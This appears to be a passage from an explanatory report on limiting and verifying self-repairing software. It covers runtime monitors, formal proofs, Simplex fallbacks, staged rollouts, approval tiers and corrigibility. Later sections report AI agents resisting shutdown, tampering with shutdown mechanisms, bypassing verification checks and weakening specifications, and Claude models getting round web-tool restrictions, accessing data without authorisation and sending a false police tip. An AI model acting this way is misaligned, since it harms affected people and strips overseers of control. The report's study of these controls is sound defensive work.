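The simplest protection is to retry in only one layer, which reduces the 64 calls to four. Google's handbook also recommends a *retry budget*, under which a program stops retrying once retries exceed, say, 10 per cent of its requests. In the earlier example, this cuts the largest possible load from three times the number of new requests to 1.1 times. The safe threshold rises from 33 requests a second to 91 (100/1.1), so a service with a normal load of 80 would recover on its own. However, users see some errors that another retry would have hidden.

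*Load shedding* means rejecting some requests immediately so that the service can answer the rest in time. Without the retry budget, the service in the example would have to reject about 58 per cent of new requests until the queue cleared. Huang and colleagues note that engineers who don't understand the feedback struggle to judge how much to shed, which prolongs outages. Servers can also discard requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

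Failover needs limits too. Envoy, a widely used program that routes traffic between services, ignores its health checks by default when fewer than half of the servers pass, on the assumption that a few struggling servers are better than none. After the October outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity one of its load balancers can remove when failed health checks trigger failover, and to slow incoming work in some systems as queues grow. It turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race between Enactors. It is also building a test of server lease recovery, the step its engineers had no procedure for.

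## What can be verified about a system that changes itself?

Retry budgets and failover limits guard against responses that engineers have foreseen. But a system that writes its own patches or recovery plans can produce a response nobody has examined. Ideally, it would prove every change harmless before making it. No method can do this for all possible changes, but a system can prove some changes harmless and refuse the rest.

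### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never deletes a customer's record" is an example.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever deletes a record. For any program *P* and input *x*, we can write a program *Q* that simulates *P* running on *x*, without giving it access to the records, and deletes a record if the simulation finishes. *Q* then deletes a record only if *P* stops, so the checker's answer about *Q* would also settle whether *P* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

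Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every possible state, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² states (about 10²⁴⁶⁶), which is too many to examine one by one.

Rice's theorem allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and engineers can still prove particular programs correct. When the checker returns "don't know", a self-changing system can keep its current code until it has a proof that the new version satisfies a stated safety property. It will then never install a change that breaks that property, but it will reject some sound repairs and leave the faults they would have fixed.

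The program that writes a change doesn't have to be trustworthy. With *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the supplier attaches a proof to a program, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take ingenuity. An unreliable AI agent can therefore propose repairs without weakening the guarantee.

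*Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes a similar rule for the actions of AI agents. Software would translate a company's business rules into logic, and an automatic solver would block any planned action it could not prove safe. A plan with a fixed list of steps is much easier to check than an arbitrary program because it has no open-ended loops.

### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem because it checks only what a program is doing now, not everything the program might do. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and stop the program before a violation. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which have the form "this never happens". A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation.

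Suppose a repair agent may read customer files but must not send messages after reading one. The monitor needs only two states to enforce this rule. It starts in "no file read" and switches to "file read" when the agent opens a customer file. From then on, it stops the agent at the first attempt to send a message.

A monitor of this kind cannot enforce a promise that something good will eventually happen, such as "the service will recover". However long an outage has lasted, recovery might still come, so the promise is never definitely broken. Stopping the program wouldn't bring the service back either. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller. The monitor can block every action by the seller except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing.

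A deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because the program has broken it once the deadline passes unmet. The monitor still can't enforce "back within 60 seconds" because it can't stop time, but it can enforce a limit on the number of steps the program takes by halting the program at that limit.

Confidentiality is also hard to enforce, because whether a message leaks a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but such a rule also blocks harmless messages.

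Researchers later proved that monitors can enforce more properties if they can hold back or insert actions. For example, a monitor could hold back a payment until the program has written the receipt.

Monitors suit self-changing systems because they don't have to analyse new code. The ban on sending messages after reading applies to any patch the system installs. But the monitor has to see every relevant step and be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Engineers also have to find every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. Even then, a monitor can only stop a repair agent from doing specified kinds of harm. It can't ensure that the agent repairs anything, because an agent that does nothing violates no safety property.

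### Rechecking a model before each change

A system can also test a proposed change on a model of itself. Models go out of date, so *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) proposes updating the model from measurements while the system runs. The system then rechecks its requirements against the updated model and, if one is no longer met, looks for a configuration that meets them all.

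They use *Markov chains*, which list the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to the others. Here is a small example with three states and steps of one hour:

| From | To working | To repairing | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Repairing | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The requirement is that the service should run for at least 4,000 hours on average before it fails. Let *W* be the expected number of hours until failure when the service is working, and *R* the expected number when it is under repair. Then

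*W* = 1 + 0.99*W* + 0.01*R* and *R* = 1 + 0.98*W*.

The solution is *W* = 101/0.02 = 5,050 hours, so the service meets its requirement.

Suppose measurements then show that 3 per cent of repairs fail, not 2 per cent. *W* falls to 101/0.03, or about 3,367 hours, and the system has to change something. A tool that halves the repair time but fails just as often would lower *W* slightly, to 100.5/0.03, or 3,350 hours, so the system rejects it. A new release that halves the number of faults would raise *W* to 201/0.03, or 6,700 hours, so the system can adopt it.

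The calculation is exact, but its inputs are estimates. If the 3 per cent comes from three failures in 100 repairs, the true rate could easily be from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, and the expected time to failure would lie between about 1,200 and 16,000 hours. Calinescu and colleagues write that the method can provide "irrefutable proof" that a new configuration meets its requirements, but the proof applies only to the model.

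Their own example is a medical service that analyses patients' data and raises an alarm if necessary. The probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm must not exceed 0.005. The analysis fails with probability *y*, 12 per cent of results call for an alarm, and the alarm fails with probability *x*, so the probability is

(1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x*.

With *y* = 0.0015 and *x* = 0.04, this comes to 0.0048, just within the limit. If *x* rises to 0.042, the service no longer meets the requirement. The system may detect this before any alarm triggered by an analysis fails, because patients can also trigger alarms themselves, and failures of those alarms raise the estimate of *x*.

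Solving the whole model after every measurement takes too long for large systems. Engineers can derive a formula like this one in advance, so the running system only has to insert new numbers. The formula holds only while the model's structure stays the same, so a repair that adds a component or reroutes requests calls for a new formula. Another method made checking up to 100 times faster by rechecking only the parts of a model that a change affects.

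### Checking a language model's recovery plan

*Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to plans written by a language model. Its system, PASE, gives the model a summary of the logs, measurements and alarms. The model assembles a plan from a library of actions, such as restarting a service, adding capacity or redirecting traffic. A second model, trained on records of past faults, simulates the plan and predicts its effect on the system's health. PASE carries out the plan only if its predicted score is high enough. Otherwise it can request another plan or log the case for later analysis.

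Tan and colleagues tested PASE on faults injected into OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. With its plans checked, PASE had a safety score of 0.89 and restored service in an average of 72 seconds. Without the check, the score was 0.58 and recovery took 77 seconds. Checking made recovery much safer and did not slow it down, probably because bad plans waste time. The main competing system took 85 seconds, so PASE was about 15 per cent faster. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of over 40 per cent, which its table of recovery times does not support.

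The check that the paper calls verification is done by a trained model, which can be wrong. It scores a workable plan above an unworkable one about 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers introduced a new kind of fault, PASE at first recovered in only 40 per cent of cases, and it needed about 15 rounds of experience to pass 80 per cent. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that PASE may still produce risky plans for very rare faults, which are also the cases where operators most need a reliable check.

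### How much a clean record proves

Without a proof, the main evidence for a repair program is its record. Suppose each repair goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean repairs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure probability that is still reasonably consistent with the record, and for large *n* the answer is about 3/*n*. If a program makes ten repairs a day, the evidence builds up as follows:

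| Clean repairs in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure probability | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 820 years |

Even these limits hold only if future faults resemble past ones, and an attacker can easily make them differ. They also depend on somebody noticing a bad repair, but many wrong patches pass their tests.

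*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50 per cent. So 1,000 hours without failure justify 50 per cent confidence in the next 1,000 and very little confidence in the next million. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as experience with very similar programs.

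Changing the program weakens this evidence. Most statistical models of debugging assume that every fix works, but a bad fix can make a program far less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the changed program for a long time. The same applies to changes in the repairer. If its developers replace the underlying AI model every month, the repairer never builds up more than about 300 repairs with any one model, which supports a limit of only 1 in 100. Rerunning old faults on the new version restores some of the evidence, but only for those faults.

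Continual repair also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running time. Eventually a fix is as likely to reduce such a system's reliability as to improve it. A self-repairing system that keeps fixing ever rarer faults may therefore make itself less reliable.

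Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping critical functions in small, separate subsystems and not relying on complex software for extreme reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### Who checks the checker?

A monitor or proof checker is also a program, and so is the compiler that builds it. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a flaw can survive in a compiler even if its source code is perfectly clean:

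1. He changed the source of a C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password.
2. He added a second change, so that when the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both changes back in.
3. He compiled this source, installed the resulting compiler and removed both changes from the source.

From then on, anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong. But each new compiler would still contain the trap, because the old compiler would insert it during the build. A system that patches its own source and rebuilds itself with its own tools has the same weakness. Even a proof that the source is correct would not reveal such a trap.

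David A. Wheeler later developed a test for such traps. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, compile the same source again with the result, and compare the final program with the suspect one bit by bit. Any difference may indicate a trap. The test works only if the second compiler does not contain the same trap.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A system that replaces its own proof checker can prove that the new checker follows the same rules, but it therefore can't prove that those rules are sound.

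Every chain of checks must end with something people trust for other reasons. Engineers try to make this *trusted base* small enough to examine closely, and they don't let the self-changing parts alter it. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel* (the central part of an operating system reduced to a minimum) with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and proved, in steps, that the C code does it. For some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled program matches the C code. Users then don't have to trust the compiler, which removes Thompson's problem for the kernel itself.

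The kernel isolates the programs that run on top of it from one another, whatever they do, so a repair agent can rewrite one component but can't reach the monitor in another. The same isolation can protect a simple fallback controller that takes over when the agent misbehaves.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the guarantee depends on:

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | They control entry to and exit from the kernel |
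| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The proof applies only once the kernel has loaded properly |
| The hardware works as the model describes | A cosmic ray can change memory, for example |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | They could overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every way that information can leak | Differences in timing can also reveal secrets |

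The developers know the last assumption is false, so the proof of confidentiality covers only the leaks that appear in the model. They consider errors in the proof much less likely than errors in the assumptions. Isabelle, the software that checked most of the proof, relies on a small core of trusted code, and a separate program can recheck its work.

The hardware assumption matters because some processors miscalculate without reporting an error. If a proof rules out the software bugs that identical copies would share, most of the remaining faults are the kind that voting among copies handles well.

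Verification also has to keep up with changes to the kernel and the machines it runs on. According to seL4 (2025), the share of Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13 to 90 per cent in a year, and one new platform needed no work from proof engineers. seL4 has also announced a completed proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors. However, seL4's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* describes a release that mainly fixed problems in unverified configurations and audited code outside the scope of the proofs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes Sison's ongoing work on proofs against timing leaks and on the missing link between the kernel's proof and proofs about the programs that use it.

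### Proofs written by AI

The original proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that each line of the kernel needed 23 lines of proof and half a day's work. He guesses that only a few hundred people can write such proofs, and predicts that AI will make verification mainstream.

AI agents are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Tests let many wrong patches through, but a sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof. If only one attempted proof in 100 is valid, the other 99 waste computing time but do no harm.

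Success rates for automated proof of seL4's theorems have risen quickly. An earlier system using GPT-4 proved 27 per cent of 340 selected theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 200,000 explained proof steps. The model is small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 52 per cent of 660 theorems. Other researchers combined a language model with a step-by-step search and Isabelle's automatic tools, and proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark.

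These tests leave out much of the work that went into the original proof. The seL4 team had already decided what to prove and divided the proof into thousands of smaller theorems, and Zhang and colleagues' model also received the relevant definitions and earlier results. The tests are a better guide to the effort of maintaining a proof, because the structure already exists and some steps need replacing after each change.

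AI has also written and verified whole programs. Lean is a programming language whose programs can include machine-checked proofs. Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean code that passed the library's test suite, then proved the code correct. The main theorem is that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. Lean, too, has a small trusted core, and independent developers have written versions of this core in other languages, so a mistake in one version doesn't necessarily affect the others.

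The programmer kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had an AI agent attack the Lean version, called lean-zip. The agent didn't know that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, it ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory errors in lean-zip's code. It did find two bugs outside the proofs:

- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no proofs at all. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data made it request more memory than the machine had, and it crashed.
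- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, calculated the size of a block of memory as 24 bytes plus the requested amount. If the requested amount was the largest possible 64-bit number, the total wrapped around to 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end of the block.

The second bug was in the trusted base, so it could affect other verified programs too. None of lean-zip's theorems was false, because they all assumed a correct runtime. Earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, also found bugs in the unverified part and none in the verified optimisation stages.

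In a larger project, AI agents wrote security software, including encryption and the protocols that secure internet connections, in SPARK, a language designed for verification. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and supervising the agents took an estimated 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable verification by hand. A saving of that size would have reduced seL4's 20 person-years to between six months and a year of one person's work. But for most of the SPARK code, the agents proved only that it would run without errors such as reading outside an array, which is much easier than proving that it does what it should.

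Even with AI, software is still easier to write than to verify. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but nobody had proved it correct. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in the answer. His comparison still matters for self-repair, because a system that accepts only proven changes can change no faster than it can prove them.

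### Proving the right thing

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but the specification may be incomplete or wrong. For example, a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's main theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed output to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. Lean-zip also has other proofs, and its test suite would catch this problem.

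In the SPARK project, the prover missed some defects, which the developers found by comparing outputs with known answers, connecting the software to other programs, or having people review the specifications. Where the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them. An agent that can edit both the code and the specification can make a proof succeed by weakening the specification. A self-repairing system should therefore prevent its repair agent from changing the specification.

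Some specifications can be written with little knowledge of a program's purpose. For example, nearly every program should never read outside its allotted memory, and proving that it doesn't would rule out many of the vulnerabilities that AI agents now find. Such properties are the most practical to prove first. But they wouldn't settle whether PHP's range() function should accept a number and a piece of text, because that depends on what its maintainers intended.

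Calinescu and colleagues identify three reasons why software may need to change after its release. The code may not meet its specification, the environment may no longer match the designers' assumptions, or the requirements may not describe what users want. A proof can rule out the first problem, and measurements can reveal the second. The system depends on its users to report the third, because it can meet its requirements even when they are wrong.

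## How can a self-managing system's authority be limited?

Engineers can prove only some of a system's changes harmless, but they can limit the damage from the rest by keeping each mistake small and reversible. This takes much less knowledge than full verification. For example, an engineer who can't tell whether an AI agent's next patch will be right can still release it to only 100 machines at first and keep the old version available.

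### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller runs a system until a simple, verified one has to take over. Crenshaw (2008) describes it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. A verified checker then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

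A flight controller's commands can't be checked like this, because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after a command is carried out. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define the switching condition exactly. A state is *recoverable* if the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe indefinitely. Some safe states are not recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not yet crashed, but it can't stop in time.

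A decision module checks the system at regular intervals. It leaves the complex controller in charge only if the system will stay safe until the next check and be in a recoverable state at that point, whatever happens in between. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately.

Take a water tank, loosely based on one of Yang and colleagues' examples, that overflows above level 10. The pump raises the level by 1 a minute, and another 1 pours in while it shuts down. The simple controller just turns off the pump, so any level up to 9 is recoverable. If the module checks every Δ*t* minutes, the complex controller may keep pumping at level *x* only if

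*x* + Δ*t* + 1 ≤ 10.

The simple controller takes over above 8.5 when checks run every half minute, but it has to take over above 7 when they run every two minutes, so slower checking leaves more of the tank unused.

The safety proof assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state. At each check, either the complex controller cannot take the system out of the recoverable region before the next check, or the simple controller takes over while the state is still recoverable. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller's code, so developers can replace that code as often as they like.

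Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight software is complex, but a second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle.

For the guarantee to hold, Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs in time. Yang and colleagues also assume that the hardware works. A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the simple controller take over unnecessarily, but a more accurate one may take too long to calculate while the system runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds this trade-off throughout existing methods. Even so, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical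 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for controllers that learn, because engineers can restrict such a controller's "operational authority" without fully verifying the controller.

A rougher version of the rule works for databases. Nobody can calculate their recoverable states as exactly as a tank's, because databases don't obey equations of motion. The fallback is usually the last good version of the software and its data, so the system is recoverable as long as it can return to that version. Deleting the only backup interrupts nothing, but it leaves the system without a working fallback, like the car near the wall. A monitor can block that deletion without knowing why the agent attempted it.

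### Permitted actions and rate limits

The simplest limit is a fixed list of permitted actions. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's self-healing orchestrator can do only eight things after a failure: retry, repair a request, substitute a tool, make a new plan, refresh its data, ask for help, provide a reduced service or stop. It also limits the number of attempts, the delay, the cost and the depth of recovery. A fixed list rules out actions that nobody foresaw, including useful new kinds of repair.

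Permitted actions can still do harm if a system takes too many of them at once. Restarting one of a service's 200 servers is routine, but restarting them all together causes an outage. A rate limit restricts the damage to roughly the permitted rate multiplied by the time people take to notice. If an agent may restart one server every five minutes and its operators notice a mistake after half an hour, it will have restarted about six servers, or 3 per cent. But if all 200 need restarting, the job takes almost 17 hours, so operators need a way to raise the limit. The limit should also cover all agents together, because ten agents with separate limits can restart ten servers in the same five minutes.

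### A bad patch on 100 machines

In a staged rollout, a patch goes to a small share of machines first and spreads only if they stay healthy. Suppose a company with 10,000 machines installs a patch on 1 per cent of them, waits an hour and counts crashes. About one healthy machine in 100 crashes in any hour, so the company sets its software to halt the rollout at five crashes or more. If crashes are independent, the results are:

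| Share of patched machines that crash in an hour | Average crashes among 100 machines | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sound patch) | 1 | 0.3% |
| 3% | 3 | 18% |
| 10% | 10 | 98% |
| 100% | 100 | 100% |

A patch that crashes every machine takes down 100 machines, and the other 9,900 never receive it. A patch that triples the crash rate will probably pass the first stage. If the next stage covers 1,000 machines, the company will see about 30 crashes instead of the expected 10, which is much easier to distinguish from chance.

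The halt works only if the fault causes crashes within the hour. A patch that leaks customers' data or miscalculates their bills passes. So does one whose defect appears only under heavy load, such as the Microsoft fix that went out gradually and then ran worldwide for three months before it contributed to an outage. The first 100 machines must also resemble the rest, because a patch that runs well on new, lightly used machines may still crash old, busy ones. The software that counts crashes and stops the rollout must run somewhere the patch can't break it.

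Halting the rollout doesn't repair the first 100 machines. If they can't start, they can't download the old version, and someone may have to fix them by hand, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty rule.

Staging also delays protection. If a security patch goes to 1, 10, 50 and then 100 per cent of machines at one-hour intervals, half the machines wait three hours for it while attackers study it. In an emergency, an operator can shorten the later waits but keep the first, because the first stage provides most of the protection against a catastrophic patch.

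### Undoing a change automatically

On many routers, an engineer can make a change that expires after a set time, such as ten minutes, unless the engineer confirms it. If the change cuts off the engineer's own connection, the engineer can't confirm it, and the router returns to its old settings. A repair agent's changes can follow the same rule, with a separate health check confirming them.

Engineers can often redesign irreversible actions so that they can be undone. For example, a storage service can hide deleted data for 30 days before erasing it, which leaves time to recover from a mistaken deletion. An agent that can delete data must not have permission to shorten this period. Such a delay would have helped PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted a volume of live data in nine seconds. Other actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be undone, so they need a check beforehand.

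### Matching approval to the possible damage

IBM's five-level scale gave a whole system one grade of autonomy. It is more useful to set the grade for each action, according to how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. A company might use tiers like these:

| Action | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Restart one server | None, but the system keeps a record |
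| Wide but possible to undo | Install a patch on every machine | None for the first stage, one person for the rest |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Erase data, email customers | One person every time |
| A change to the limits | Raise a rate limit, turn off a monitor | Two people, with tools the system can't use |

Google's AI Operator already follows part of this pattern, since it acts without approval only on minor incidents. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that checks every change an AI agent tries to make to a cloud system, and compares this gate with Simplex. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change makes sense is only probably correct. Simplex has a firmer basis because it checks a mathematical condition.

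### How much human approval helps

Approval takes time that defenders may not have. CrowdStrike reported that in 2024 criminal intruders took 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine they controlled to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. An engineer who answers an alert in 15 minutes would be in time to stop the average intruder from reaching a second machine, but not the fastest.

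A system can avoid much of this delay by taking a mild, temporary action first. It might isolate the suspect machine for 30 minutes and ask a person whether to continue. It would wait for the answer before erasing the machine. A false alarm would then take one machine offline for half an hour.

Approval also helps only if reviewers notice bad proposals, and experiments suggest that a computer's recommendation makes this harder. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid. When the aid failed to report certain events, students using it responded to only 59 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed it.

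Expertise reduces the influence of wrong automated suggestions but doesn't remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

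The instructions reviewers receive also matter. In an experiment with 150 developers, Larissa Braz and colleagues (2022) found that asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability in the code they reviewed. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement. None of these studies tested engineers who approve an AI agent's repairs during an outage, when they would have less time and more pressure to agree.

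Review gets worse as the number of changes needing approval grows. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes a day, two of them harmful, and each takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours, nearly all of it spent on sound changes, and a reviewer who catches half of the harmful ones still lets one through each day. If only the ten changes that are hard to undo need approval, review takes under two hours, and the reviewer has time to test each change before approving it. The other limits on the agent then have to contain the mistakes among the remaining 90.

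### When self-defence works against the operator

Self-repair can interfere with legitimate control even in simple software. If an engineer stops one of five copies of a program, Kubernetes starts another. Tools that protect configuration files undo edits an engineer makes directly on the machine. Both compare the current state with a stored one, which doesn't reveal whether a change was maintenance or sabotage. A system that treats every change as damage will undo its operators' work, but one that accepts every change can be taken over by any attacker who gains access.

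Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system capable of planning has a further reason to resist being switched off or given a different goal. Whatever its current goal, it will usually achieve less of it if either happens. Protecting itself and its goal is therefore a useful step, even if nobody programmed it to value survival.

Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) called the opposite disposition *corrigibility*. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises their conditions, a corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, and preserves and repairs its safety measures.

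This behaviour is hard to produce with rewards. Suppose a system earns 10 points for finishing a job and none if its operators shut it down, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening. Disabling the off switch gains it 3 points on average, so it will disable the switch if doing so loses it fewer than 3 points. If shutdown earns 20 points instead, the system does best by getting itself shut down. Soares and colleagues examined a correction that makes the two outcomes exactly equal. The system then gains nothing by interfering with the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

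*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward that an agent adds up over time can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' conditions. It proposes separate goals in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh leaving the off switch alone.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a more optimistic answer in 2017 with the *off-switch game*. If a system's goal is to do what its operator wants, but it is uncertain what that is, the operator's veto is useful information. Suppose the system estimates that a repair has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the operator and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for an operator who vetoes only harmful repairs has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the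 system does better with a working off switch.

This incentive disappears as the system grows more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the repair is good, acting is worth 9.8. Waiting for an operator who decides wrongly one time in ten is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.9. The system would therefore bypass the operator, even though its confidence could be mistaken. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result also assumes a system that already pursues its operator's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did themselves, that a system with another source of the same information might disable the switch and learn what it needs from that source before deciding.

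The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes an agent that compares only futures in which it runs for the same length of time, so it would never give up anything to run for longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because operators would want it to ask to be shut down if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

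Most self-managing software, such as a restart rule, does not plan and so would not resist shutdown. But an AI agent can resist shutdown to finish an ordinary task, even without a fixed long-term goal. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites tests from the same year in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

### Keeping control outside the system

Engineers can keep control of current systems without solving the theoretical problem by placing the authority to change or stop a system where the system can't reach it. An operator signs each command with a secret key on a separate device. A small component outside the agent checks the signature against a public key that the agent can't alter. It also checks a serial number, so an attacker can't resend a recorded command. The defences accept signed changes and treat all others as damage, so they can resist tampering without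 blocking the operator.

Operators should be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. If its access credentials expire every 15 minutes and a separate service renews them, operators can end the renewals, and the agent will lose access within 15 minutes unless it can issue credentials to itself.

The keys then become the main target. A company can require signatures from any two of three operators. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each key, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.03 per cent. If the company is equally likely to lose each key, it has the same chance of losing at least two and being locked out of its own system. This is the same formula as for majority voting, and it also stops applying if all three keys are in one safe. A signature shows only who approved a change, so an operator can still approve a bad patch that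 comes with a convincing explanation.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Recent experience at Anthropic shows why limits should not depend on the agent's own restraint. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes how its Claude models, working on real websites and servers, exploited a server flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data without the required token or fee, and got around the limits of their web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

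In most of these cases, which Anthropic calls "persistence", Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A repair agent that lacks permission for an obvious fix would be in a similar situation.

One case was more a failure to recognise that a website was real. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

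Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch the behaviour reliably. The company says these tools blocked every case in the report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already described a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

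Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic investigated itself and did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed. Anthropic's report therefore shows that such workarounds happen, but not how often. Tools that block known cases may also miss new ones. Anthropic's review began in July and was still running when it published the report.

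### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal rules on limiting automated authority, but they don't apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely, and they must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its recommendations. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also covers backup plans, protection against manipulated training data, and measures to prevent biased output from reinforcing itself in systems that continue to learn.

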